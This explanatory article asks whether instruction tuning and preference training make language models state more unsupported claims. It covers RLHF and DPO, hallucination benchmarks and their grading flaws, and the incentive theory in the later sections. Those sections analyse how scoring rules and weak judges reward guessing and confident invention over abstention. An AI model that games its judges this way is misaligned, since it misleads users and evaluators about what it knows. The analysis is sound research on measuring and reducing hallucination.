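# Does instruction tuning for helpfulness increase unsupported statements in language models?

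## Training stages, helpfulness and unsupported statements

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in two broad phases. They first train the network to predict a large body of text, mostly from the web, and then tune it to respond to requests in ways people like. These assistants sometimes state things that have no basis in fact or in the documents a user supplied, which most people call hallucination. The narrower question here is whether the tuning phase makes hallucination more common, and the answer depends on what the tuning rewards and what counts as a basis.

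A *base model* has learned only to predict text, and a *tuned model* is a base model that has gone through one or more further stages of training. "Instruction tuning" can mean just training on example requests and answers, or, more broadly, it can also include training on people's preferences. The question about helpfulness concerns the broader sense, because much of a model's helpfulness comes from training on raters' preferences.

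### From text prediction to an assistant

A base model continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest edition September 2026) gives an example in which two models received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, an online gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answered in two sentences that Bush was president and that he served two terms, with the start and end dates. Sometimes a base model doesn't answer at all. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue the pattern by asking about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

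Training a model to predict text rewards it for giving a high probability to whichever token actually came next, even when the text repeats a popular falsehood. Models still get most of their knowledge of the world from this training, according to *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good answer, and train the network to reproduce the answers. The loss function is the same as before, but developers mask out the request so that the network learns only to produce the response. The classic example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and assembled roughly 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations of the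 desired behaviour. By 2024, datasets had grown much larger. Lambert puts the SFT stage of Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, at about a million examples, most of them synthetic. SFT trains the network to match each demonstration token by token, so if a demonstrator included a fact in the answer, training pushes the network towards stating that fact, whether or not the network had already learned it.

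A demonstration shows one acceptable answer. Preference training supplies a different kind of information, namely which of several answers is better. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers to the same prompt and had them rank these, for about 33,000 prompts. They then trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the rankings. It assigns each answer a single number r, fitted so that

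P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split among raters, and a one-point lead for answer A predicts that raters will prefer it about 73% of the time. The formula does not distinguish an answer that won because it was true from one that won because it was pleasant to read.

Reinforcement learning then uses these scores. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (PPO in Ouyang and colleagues' work) adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying from the SFT model limits the adjustment, because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements and a strong optimiser will find its mistakes. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the whole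 answer gets one score, an invented sentence among nine sound ones lowers that score only if raters tend to notice such inventions and mark answers down for them.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Developers take pairs of preferred and rejected answers and train the network directly to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Like RLHF, DPO trains the model to give answers that judges prefer. The judge may be a person or another language model.

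The newest common stage, which *Tulu 3* (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the judge with a program. The program checks the model's output, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem, and rewards the output if it passes. In one widely used version, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes, the algorithm samples a group of answers to each question and credits each according to how its reward compares with the rest of the group. This stage explicitly rewards correctness, but only in the part of the output that the program can check, so an incidental remark about who first proved the theorem doesn't affect the reward.

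Developers no longer run these stages once each in a fixed order. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train separate specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and then distil them into one. Many rounds of training therefore separate a released assistant from its base model, and comparing the two does not show which round caused a difference between them.

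### What "helpful" means in practice

None of these training objectives contains a term for helpfulness. Helpfulness means whatever demonstrators write and raters prefer. Ouyang and colleagues write that they wanted models to help users with their tasks, but because a prompt's intention is often unclear, they relied on their contractors' judgment and used preference ratings as their main metric. The contractors had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted.

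The contractors' guidance for the final evaluations described a helpful answer as one that uses clear language, addresses the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and asks for clarification when the request is too confusing. It covered truthfulness under a separate heading, which warned against making up details in a summary. But the model learned from training data that contractors had labelled under different priorities, with helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. They say they left the conflict between these priorities unresolved during training because a model that learns to refuse some requests may over-generalise and refuse innocuous ones.

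The mix of requests also matters. Open-ended generation made up about 46% of the prompts in the ranking data and brainstorming another 11%, while summaries and questions about a supplied text together made up less than 7%. The illustrative prompts include a request for a story in which a bear befriends a seal, which requires invention, and a request to look up "cowboy" on Google and report the results. A model with no web connection must either invent those results or decline, and a rater then has to decide which is more helpful.

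Tone and detail also affect the same score. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) lists helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style among the things that preference training steers towards. Lambert regards style as the larger part of the change, and illustrates it with two answers to a question about sleeping better. The early-model answer is one sentence with three pieces of advice. The richer answer has headings, numbered steps and about ten recommendations, some with explanations, such as that morning light sets the circadian rhythm. Many people would prefer the richer answer, but it also contains several times as many claims that could be wrong.

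Some developers and researchers go further and reward invention itself. *Creativity training* uses the methods described above, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, to reward creative writing, novelty or unusual associations. Invention is fine in a short story, and Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, even remark that open-ended generation "requires the model to hallucinate text". It becomes a problem when the model also invents things in tasks that don't call for it. The guidance for InstructGPT's raters gave an example of each case: an email to Socrates may make up its context, but a polite reply to a real email should not say that the sender is free next weekend.

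### Unsupported by what?

An unsupported statement is a claim that the relevant reference does not back up. The reference may be a document the user supplied, facts about the world, or the model's own knowledge, and a claim can be supported by one of these but not another.

Maynez and colleagues studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament, had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. A language model fine-tuned for summarisation described "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate" in the 2016 election. Taken claim by claim:

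| Claim in the summary | Against the article | Against the world |
|---|---|---|
| The contest is for mayor of London | Supported | True |
| The election is in 2016 | Absent | True |
| The politician is Zac Goldwin | Contradicted | False; there is no such Conservative MP |
| He wants to be Labour's candidate | Contradicted | False |

The article mentions only that the current mayor will step down "next year", so "2016" must have come from elsewhere, presumably the model's training text. The year is correct, but the article does not support it. The journalist's summary also added the year, so a model trained to imitate such summaries gets credit for adding facts from outside the article.

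*Faithfulness* is agreement with a document or instruction supplied to the model, and *factuality* is agreement with the world. "2016" is factual but unfaithful, whereas an accurate summary of a mistaken document is faithful but not factual. Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues would accept one if it improves the summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also allows that it could do so. That seems reasonable for a sports report but much less so for a summary of a patient's notes, where the reader needs to know what the notes contain.

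Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, show that whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on the reference used to check it. In one example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, and a researcher who works on general questions might not. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to declare a reference and a rule for conflicts between sources. Each claim in an answer is then labelled true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This definition requires more evidence to call something a hallucination than that of Maynez and colleagues, who count any span the document doesn't support. If a model states that a fictional country has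 two million inhabitants and the reference has no population figure, Liu and colleagues mark the claim unknown. It is still an unsupported statement, a term that covers both unknown and false claims.

The model's own knowledge is the hardest of these references to determine. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the training data as a proxy for it. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo. The answer is out of date, and so not factual, but it is consistent with the training data. By contrast, if the same model describes the stock of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, nothing in its training data supports the description. Bang and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for conflicts with the training data or the input, and treat factual error as a separate problem. Huang and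 colleagues count factual errors as hallucinations too. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects which errors a published hallucination rate includes.

Training data are an imperfect stand-in for a model's beliefs, because the model may be unable to produce a fact that appears in them. Ideally, one would compare the model's statements with its beliefs directly, but Ouyang and colleagues concede that they had no way to determine beliefs from the network, so they measured truthfulness instead.

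### Three questions in one

In an invented example, a model faces 100 factual questions, can recall the answers to 60, attempts 70 and gets 10 wrong. Tuning could increase the number of false statements in different ways. It might damage recall, so that the model knows only 50 answers, still attempts 70 and gets 20 wrong. It might leave recall at 60 but lead the model to attempt 95 questions and get 35 wrong. Or it might leave recall and attempts unchanged but add two details to each of the 70 answers. If one in ten of those details is false, that adds 14 false statements to the original 10. A single "hallucination rate" can rise in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them.

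It is better to ask separately whether tuning changes what the model can recall, how often it attempts an answer, and how many claims it makes.

Researchers disagree about what tuning does in general, which matters for recall. LIMA, a paper about fine-tuning on small datasets, proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge during pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use. If so, tuning should have little effect on recall. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong for modern models, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, which is more than a change of format. He is more sympathetic to the idea that tuning draws out abilities already latent in the base model, but expects even this to hold only for light training recipes. Training DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, took about 147,000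 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and 2.8 million of pretraining, and reinforcement learning's share has grown since. Neither view settles how tuning affects recall of a particular fact. Tuning could also make a fact easier to recall, because the model now answers questions instead of continuing them.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines *abstention* as a model's refusal to provide an answer. A model may abstain because the query has no answer, because it lacks the knowledge, or because a harmful answer would go against human values. The attempt rate is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining. Bang and colleagues point out that abstaining when uncertain prevents invented content without adding any knowledge. Tuning can therefore make a model look more reliable without changing what it knows, and safety training that makes it refuse more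 questions can have the same effect by accident. The attempt rate is hard to define for base models, because a base model may respond to a question with three more questions, which is neither an answer nor a refusal.

An answer with more claims is more likely to contain an error, even when each claim is as reliable as before. If every claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with three claims contains at least one error about 14% of the time, and an answer with ten claims about 40% of the time. A reader who wanted the detail may accept that higher risk. Hedging complicates the count because "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and a tuned model can switch from one to the other without adding a sentence. Liu and colleagues argue that an evaluation should distinguish between them.

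## How studies measure unsupported statements and separate the causes

A published hallucination rate depends on what the researchers counted and what they divided by, so the same change in a model can look like an improvement on one measure and a decline on another.

### Short questions with one right answer

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, is the standard test of this kind. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The researchers kept a question only if a second trainer independently gave the same answer and at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Because the questions were chosen for their difficulty,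 a SimpleQA score doesn't estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use.

A language model then grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct answer contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. Any contradiction, even a hedged one, makes the answer incorrect. For example, if Wout Weghorst scored the goal, an answer that names him but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect. "I don't know" and advice to search the internet both count as not attempted.

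Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a similar test, *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Before each question, they tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. They also grade some answers as partially correct, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on the other 30. After tuning, it gets 45 right and 50 wrong, and abstains on 5. These counts give the following values for the common measures.

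| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 40% | 45% |
| Attempt rate | 70% | 95% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 57% | 47% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 30% | 50% |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 91% |
| SimpleQA F-score | 47% | 46% |
| Omniscience Index | 10 | −5 |

A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would show an improvement of five points. If the results on the 70 questions that the model attempted before tuning stayed the same, the 25 new attempts added 5 right answers and 20 wrong ones. This suggests more guessing with unchanged recall, but the totals could also be the same if the model had forgotten some facts and learned others. Requiring both versions to answer every question would help distinguish these cases.

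The F-score hardly changes. Wei and colleagues define it as the harmonic mean of the two accuracy figures, or 2C / (N + A) for C correct answers, N questions and A attempts. They acknowledge that it can reward guessing. Under this formula, an extra guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 47% can therefore raise its expected score with a guess that has a 24% chance of being right.

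As a remedy, Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and −p for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds p / (1 + p), which is 50% for p = 1 and 90% for p = 9. Jackson and colleagues chose p = 1 for their Omniscience Index, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions. A model that always abstained would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

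The "hallucination rate" that Jackson and colleagues report is the fifth measure in the table, wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. It describes how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, but is easily mistaken for the chance that a given answer is false. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and an accuracy of 39%. Those figures imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions for Haiku and 39 for Grok 4. Leaving partially correct answers aside, about 42% of the answers Haiku gave were right, compared with about 50% for Grok 4, so Haiku's answers were less reliable despite its much lower hallucination rate.

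Studies can also use short questions to test calibration. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage and found that it was consistently higher than the share of answers the models got right. The researchers also asked a model the same question 100 times and found that the more often it repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct.

### Long answers, claim by claim

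Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) measured long answers directly in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and set aside cases where a model abstained. Annotators broke each biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. Other annotators checked every fact against the English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The score is the share of supported facts in an answer, averaged over answers. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

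ChatGPT scored 58% with about 35 facts per answer, and the older InstructGPT scored 42% with about 26. But ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests and InstructGPT declined almost none, which presumably helped ChatGPT's score. Which biographies a model declines could matter a great deal, since ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. For all the systems tested, facts near the end of an answer were also less accurate than those near the beginning, so the facts a model adds by writing more may be less reliable.

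The remainder of a FActScore includes irrelevant facts as well as unsupported ones, so it is not an error rate. PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, scored 71.5%. The published label counts imply that about 12% of its facts were unsupported and another 16% were irrelevant, often because the system had copied unrelated search results. "Not supported" also does not always mean false. For example, the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities was labelled unsupported because his Wikipedia page doesn't mention it. The method also gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong criminal conviction. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, states this assumption explicitly.

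Suppose that 8 of 10 claims in a long answer are supported before tuning and 21 of 25 afterwards. Precision rises from 80% to 84%, but the number of unsupported claims doubles from two to four. The answer also contains 13 more supported claims. The tuned model would look more truthful in a study that reports only precision, and less truthful in one that counts unsupported claims per answer.

A model that writes almost nothing can also score well if precision is the only measure. In *Lost in Diffusion*, Guo and Tan (2026) gave several tuned models 250 open-ended questions about Wikipedia topics. Dream-7B-Instruct had a precision of 0.95, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But Dream refused or returned empty text for nearly all the questions, and made 23 claims in total, compared with Qwen's 13,281.

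LongFact, a set of prompts about concepts and particular objects, comes with a measure that takes length into account. An automatic procedure, SAFE, splits each answer into claims and checks each claim by web search. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, the number of facts a reader wants, capped at 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The choice of K can change the result considerably. Bang and colleagues cite a score for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. With K = 32, the long answer in the example above goes from 38% to 74%, but the score does not show that the number of unsupported claims doubled.

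LongFact results also provide little evidence about whether tuned models make more claims without being asked. Studies that follow the SAFE procedure, such as *FactAlign* (2024), add a request for as many details and examples as possible to each prompt, so the number of claims depends partly on that request.

### Checks against a document, and TruthfulQA

Other tests give the model a document and check only whether the document supports the answer. The search software company Vectara gives models short documents to summarise and uses a trained classifier to judge whether each summary is consistent with its source. In RAGTruth, human annotators marked the unsupported parts of answers that models had written from supplied material. RAGAS, a tool for evaluating systems that retrieve passages before answering, uses the claim-by-claim method. A language model splits the answer into claims, and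 the faithfulness score is the share of claims that the retrieved passages support.

Because the model is given the facts, these tests depend less on recall, and a change in the score is better evidence of whether the model adds things. But a true addition counts against the model, and a model can score perfectly by copying sentences. Comparisons with base models are also difficult because summarisation depends on following instructions, which is why Guo and Tan left it out of their main tests. A tuned model may be more faithful than its base model on such a test only because it is better at following the instruction to summarise.

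TruthfulQA consists of questions on which many people hold false beliefs, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It comes in two forms. In one, the model writes an answer, which graders compare with lists of true and false reference answers. In the multiple-choice form, researchers check whether the model assigns a higher probability to a true reference answer than to the false ones. This form is convenient for base models because there is no prose to grade and the model can't refuse. But it doesn't test what the model asserts when it writes freely. A model may rank "nothing in particular happens" above "you will get arthritis" and still write a paragraph with three invented medical claims. It may also rank a false answer highest but express uncertainty in conversation. A higher multiple-choice score is evidence that the model discriminates better between the listed answers,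 but only weak evidence about how many unsupported statements it makes.

### Errors in the grading

The oldest automatic method compares strings of text. Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer equals the reference after minor clean-up, so a tuned model that replies in a full sentence can be marked wrong even when its answer is right. Token F1 is more lenient because it measures the overlap in words, but it still penalizes extra words. For the award question above, the correct sentence "The award went to Michio Sugeno in 2010" shares two of its eight words with the reference and scores 0.40, while the wrong answer "Michio Suzuki" scores 0.50. Tuning makes answers wordier, so string matching can make a change in format look like a loss of knowledge.

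String matching also gives "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. In the example of 100 questions, a study that counts "I don't know" as an error would report that errors fell from 60% to 55%, although wrong answers rose from 30 to 50. A study can also give refusals too much credit. Guo and Tan asked models to describe medicines and species that don't exist and counted refusals as successes. Dream-7B-Instruct often replied that it couldn't provide information on medications, and it got credit whether or not it had detected that the medicine was fictitious.

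More recent graders separate abstentions explicitly, but they define them differently. The instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) forbid marking an abstention as incorrect and treat even a random guess as an attempt. *Cortex* (2026) groups refusals with answers too vague to make a factual claim. Under the published definitions, a model that gives only the correct year when asked for a month and year would be marked "not attempted" in SimpleQA, "partially correct" in AA-Omniscience and "incorrect" in *Cortex*. If tuning makes a model vaguer, its measured error rate therefore depends on which rule the study applied.

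Language models grade answers better than string matching does, though not perfectly. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several automatic measures with human labels on dialogues and question answering. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels most, scoring 0.74 on average, where chance would score between 0.50 and 0.56. A trained consistency classifier did no better than chance. On two of the dialogue sets, this classifier and a measure of similarity in meaning labelled every answer a hallucination and still looked fairly accurate, because most of the answers were hallucinations. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low similarity scores but good marks from GPT-4, so the choice of measure could reverse the conclusion about them.

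Random grading errors mostly make differences look smaller. Guo and Tan's automatic judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 84% of 300 claims. If it misjudged 16% of both supported and unsupported claims, a true difference between 80% and 84% precision would appear as less than three points. Errors that depend on style are more serious because they can produce a difference where none exists. The benchmarks also contain mistakes. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA items are faulty, based on a third trainer's answers to 1,000 of the questions.

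### Controls that separate helpfulness from truthfulness

Even with perfect grading, two models can score differently for reasons other than their training, and the most obvious is the prompt. Researchers often show a base model a few solved examples so that it answers at all, but give the tuned model only the question, in a chat format. Any difference then reflects both the training and the prompt. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) compares two prompts on the same questions. One asked for a single concise sentence, and the other asked for supporting passages and an admission when the material was insufficient. In one configuration, the second prompt raised the mean faithfulness score from 0.61 to 0.77 without any training.

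A fair comparison therefore gives both models the same text, preferably in several versions. The task can still differ slightly, because an instruction such as "answer only if you are confident" affects only a model that follows instructions. Running the test with and without such a line helps.

Fine-tuning on almost anything can change a model's answers, so comparing a model trained to be friendly with the original doesn't isolate the effect of friendliness. Researchers who train their own models therefore need a neutral control, such as a second copy trained on the same conversations in an ordinary tone. Studies of released models lack this control. Guo and Tan found that one tuned model, LLaDA2.0-mini, rejected fictitious names far more often than a comparable model, but 564 of its 1,215 refusals used the phrase "As of now, there is no...". They could not tell whether the model recognised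 its own uncertainty better or had acquired a habit of refusing.

To distinguish lost knowledge from increased guessing, researchers can sort questions before tuning by whether the base model can reliably answer them. New errors on questions it could answer suggest that tuning weakened the model's knowledge or its access to that knowledge. If the new errors are on questions that the base model couldn't answer and abstained from, they suggest that the tuned model attempts more questions. Sorting by a single answer is unreliable because some correct answers are lucky guesses. When the tuned model gets those questions wrong, tuning will seem to have removed knowledge that the base model never had. Asking each question many times reduces this problem because answers that a model repeats are more often correct.

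Controlling answer length helps account for differences in the number of claims. Levy and colleagues had scored many of their systems on one-sentence answers and worried that the short answers had inflated the results. For 50 questions, they kept the model and the retrieved passages fixed and asked for a short answer, an answer with no guidance on length, and a detailed answer.

| Prompt | Mean length (tokens) | Faithfulness | Faithfulness adjusted for length |
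|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| No guidance | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Detailed | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

The short answers scored 0.18 higher than the detailed ones before the adjustment and 0.11 lower after it. Levy and colleagues attribute all of the short answers' apparent advantage to brevity, because shorter answers contain fewer claims to verify. That explanation is incomplete, because faithfulness is the share of claims that are supported, and adding claims lowers it only if they are less well supported than the rest. Min and colleagues found this pattern for facts late in a biography.

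The size of the reversal also deserves some caution. Length had almost no correlation with faithfulness among the short answers or those with no guidance, and a clear negative correlation only among the detailed answers. Applying one slope to all three groups therefore probably lowers the short answers' adjusted faithfulness too much. Even so, the raw gap is poor evidence that asking for brevity makes a model more careful with its sources. Studies should still report both the raw and adjusted gaps, because a reader of the detailed answer gets all its unsupported claims.

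Reporting helpfulness and truth on separate axes avoids having to decide how much of one to give up for the other. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) plots the share of supported facts against informativeness, which it formally defines as the number of facts in the answer, correct or not. An invented detail therefore makes an answer more informative. It would be clearer to plot the number of supported claims against the number of unsupported claims. In the earlier example, the long answer moves from 8 supported and 2 unsupported claims to 21 supported and 4 unsupported.

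Scoring on two axes also shows whether a model can trade one for the other on request. Gong and colleagues told a tuned 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to include only information it was 90% confident about. At least 90% of the facts were supported in 3.8% of its biographies, compared with 5.5% without that instruction. After they trained the model on examples with the least certain facts removed, the figure was 12.6%.

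The judge in the final test should be independent of the judge that supplied the training reward. During training, a model can learn what its judge overlooks, and the same judge will overlook it again in the test. A judge model from a different developer is better, and human labels on a sample are better still, though even independent judges disagree. Levy and colleagues used GPT-5.1 both to write answers and to grade them, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 regrade 80 of the answers. The averages were close, at 0.88 and 0.86, but only 66% of the individual scores were within 0.1 of each other. GPT-5.1's scores correlated well with those of two human annotators on 50 answers (0.83). When two language models instead compared answers in pairs, the resulting ranking of 12 system configurations correlated at −0.36 with the original ranking.

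## Theoretical reasons to expect a rise or a fall

There are theoretical reasons to expect instruction tuning to increase unsupported statements, based on what tuning rewards, and to expect it to reduce them, based on what base models already get wrong.

### Copying people who know more than the model

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture on truthfulness that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up. When a demonstration contains a fact that the model hasn't learned, the model may memorise it, but it may also pick up a general habit of giving specific answers whether or not it knows them. Conversely, a demonstrator who writes "I don't know" about something the model does know teaches it to withhold the answer.

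The loss function has the strongest effect on these unfamiliar facts. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning raises the score of each token in a demonstration in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model gives a familiar surname a probability of 95%, 1 − p is 0.05. For an unfamiliar surname at 1%, it is 0.99, so the increase is about 20 times as large.

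Adding "I don't know" answers to the demonstrations doesn't necessarily reduce unsupported statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses questions with arbitrary answers, such as people's birthdays, where the training text sometimes gives the answer and sometimes "I don't know". A model fitted to this text learns how often the writers abstained, which needn't match what the model itself can answer. The paper proves that if the model fits the text well, its error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the text. The proof is about pretraining, but supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, so the same problem should affect a model that fits its demonstrations equally well.

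A weak point of Schulman's argument is its assumption that a model which learns to state one unfamiliar fact will form a habit of inventing others. Nothing in the loss guarantees this, and researchers have had to test it by fine-tuning models on facts they didn't know. The argument also covers only errors that come from ignorance. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models which of two similar scientists fitted a description, and the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight configurations. The models made many of these errors despite answering the relevant factual questions correctly when asked them separately. Hu and colleagues attribute such errors to strong associations from pretraining, and matching demonstrations to a model's knowledge wouldn't obviously fix them.

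### Scores that give nothing for "I don't know"

The scoring rule that Wei and colleagues suggested gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts c points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is q − c(1 − q). Answering therefore scores better on average than abstaining only when q is above the threshold of c / (1 + c).

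| Penalty c | Answering pays above | Expected score at q = 30% | Expected score at q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.80 | −0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues prove that if wrong answers and abstentions both score 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Even guessing a birthday, with a one in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric under which an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer with some invented content.

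As a remedy, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a target of 75%, the deduction should be 3 points, but the paper prints 2, which would set the threshold at 67%.

This is a convincing argument about how to take a test, but benchmark scores affect a model only indirectly, when its developers choose training recipes and model versions that score well. That pressure is probably real, but the theorem doesn't show how strong it is. The arithmetic applies more directly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, if wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0.

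Even there, the incentive to guess varies by question when the algorithm compares answers within a group. If a group contains eight guesses and each has a 30% chance of being right, there is a 94% chance that at least one succeeds, and any abstention in the group then scores below average. For eight guesses at someone's birthday, the chance is only about 2%. When every answer in the group scores 0, the model has no incentive to guess rather than abstain. So this kind of training mostly rewards guessing on questions the model sometimes gets right, and it produces guesses on hopeless questions only if the model generalizes the habit to them. The TruthRL experiments use a reward that ranks abstention above a wrong answer.

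### Judges who cannot check the answer

A penalty for wrong answers only works if the judge notices them. Suppose the judge catches a share v of false answers and treats the rest as right. Some algebra on the scoring rule above shows that answering now pays when

q > 1 − 1 / (v(1 + c)).

Weak checking can cancel a fairly heavy penalty. With c = 3, the threshold is 75% if the judge catches every error and 50% if the judge catches half. If the judge catches only a quarter, the threshold is zero, and a completely invented answer scores as well on average as admitting ignorance.

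Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, add that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models learn this preference. They also report that language models acting as judges rate longer answers higher and miss subtle errors. These are empirical claims that need to be settled by studies of raters. The theoretical claim is that optimisation will amplify whatever the judges favour.

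Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, the optimal model's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by e^(kR), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Here R is the answer's reward, and k grows as the penalty gets weaker. Suppose a model invents an answer 20% of the time and abstains otherwise, and inventing earns one more point of reward than abstaining. If k = 2, the optimal model invents an answer 65% of the time.

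Judges who can't check claims reward specificity and confidence, which true and false claims can share. Tuning a model to please these judges should therefore make it produce more claims and fewer hedges, with no loss of knowledge, and some of the extra claims will be false. Where judges can check claims, the same optimisation should reduce errors, because judges can mark down claims they recognise as false.

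### A loss that keeps falling

The loss function of DPO raises a different worry. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l to the same prompt, the loss is

L = −ln σ(βΔ), where Δ = ln[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − ln[π(l) / π_ref(l)].

π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the same probability for the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z). Training minimises the average of L over the pairs. The gap Δ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does, so it starts at zero. The constant β sets how quickly the loss falls as the gap grows.

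| Gap Δ (with β = 0.1) | Loss | Push towards a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |

The loss gradient with respect to the gap Δ has size βσ(−βΔ), which shrinks quickly as the gap grows but never reaches zero. The reference model sets the starting point, and with a larger β, a smaller change in the gap produces the same reduction in loss. With β = 0.2, the loss reaches 0.0067 at a gap of 25. Neither the reference model nor β limits how large the gap can become.

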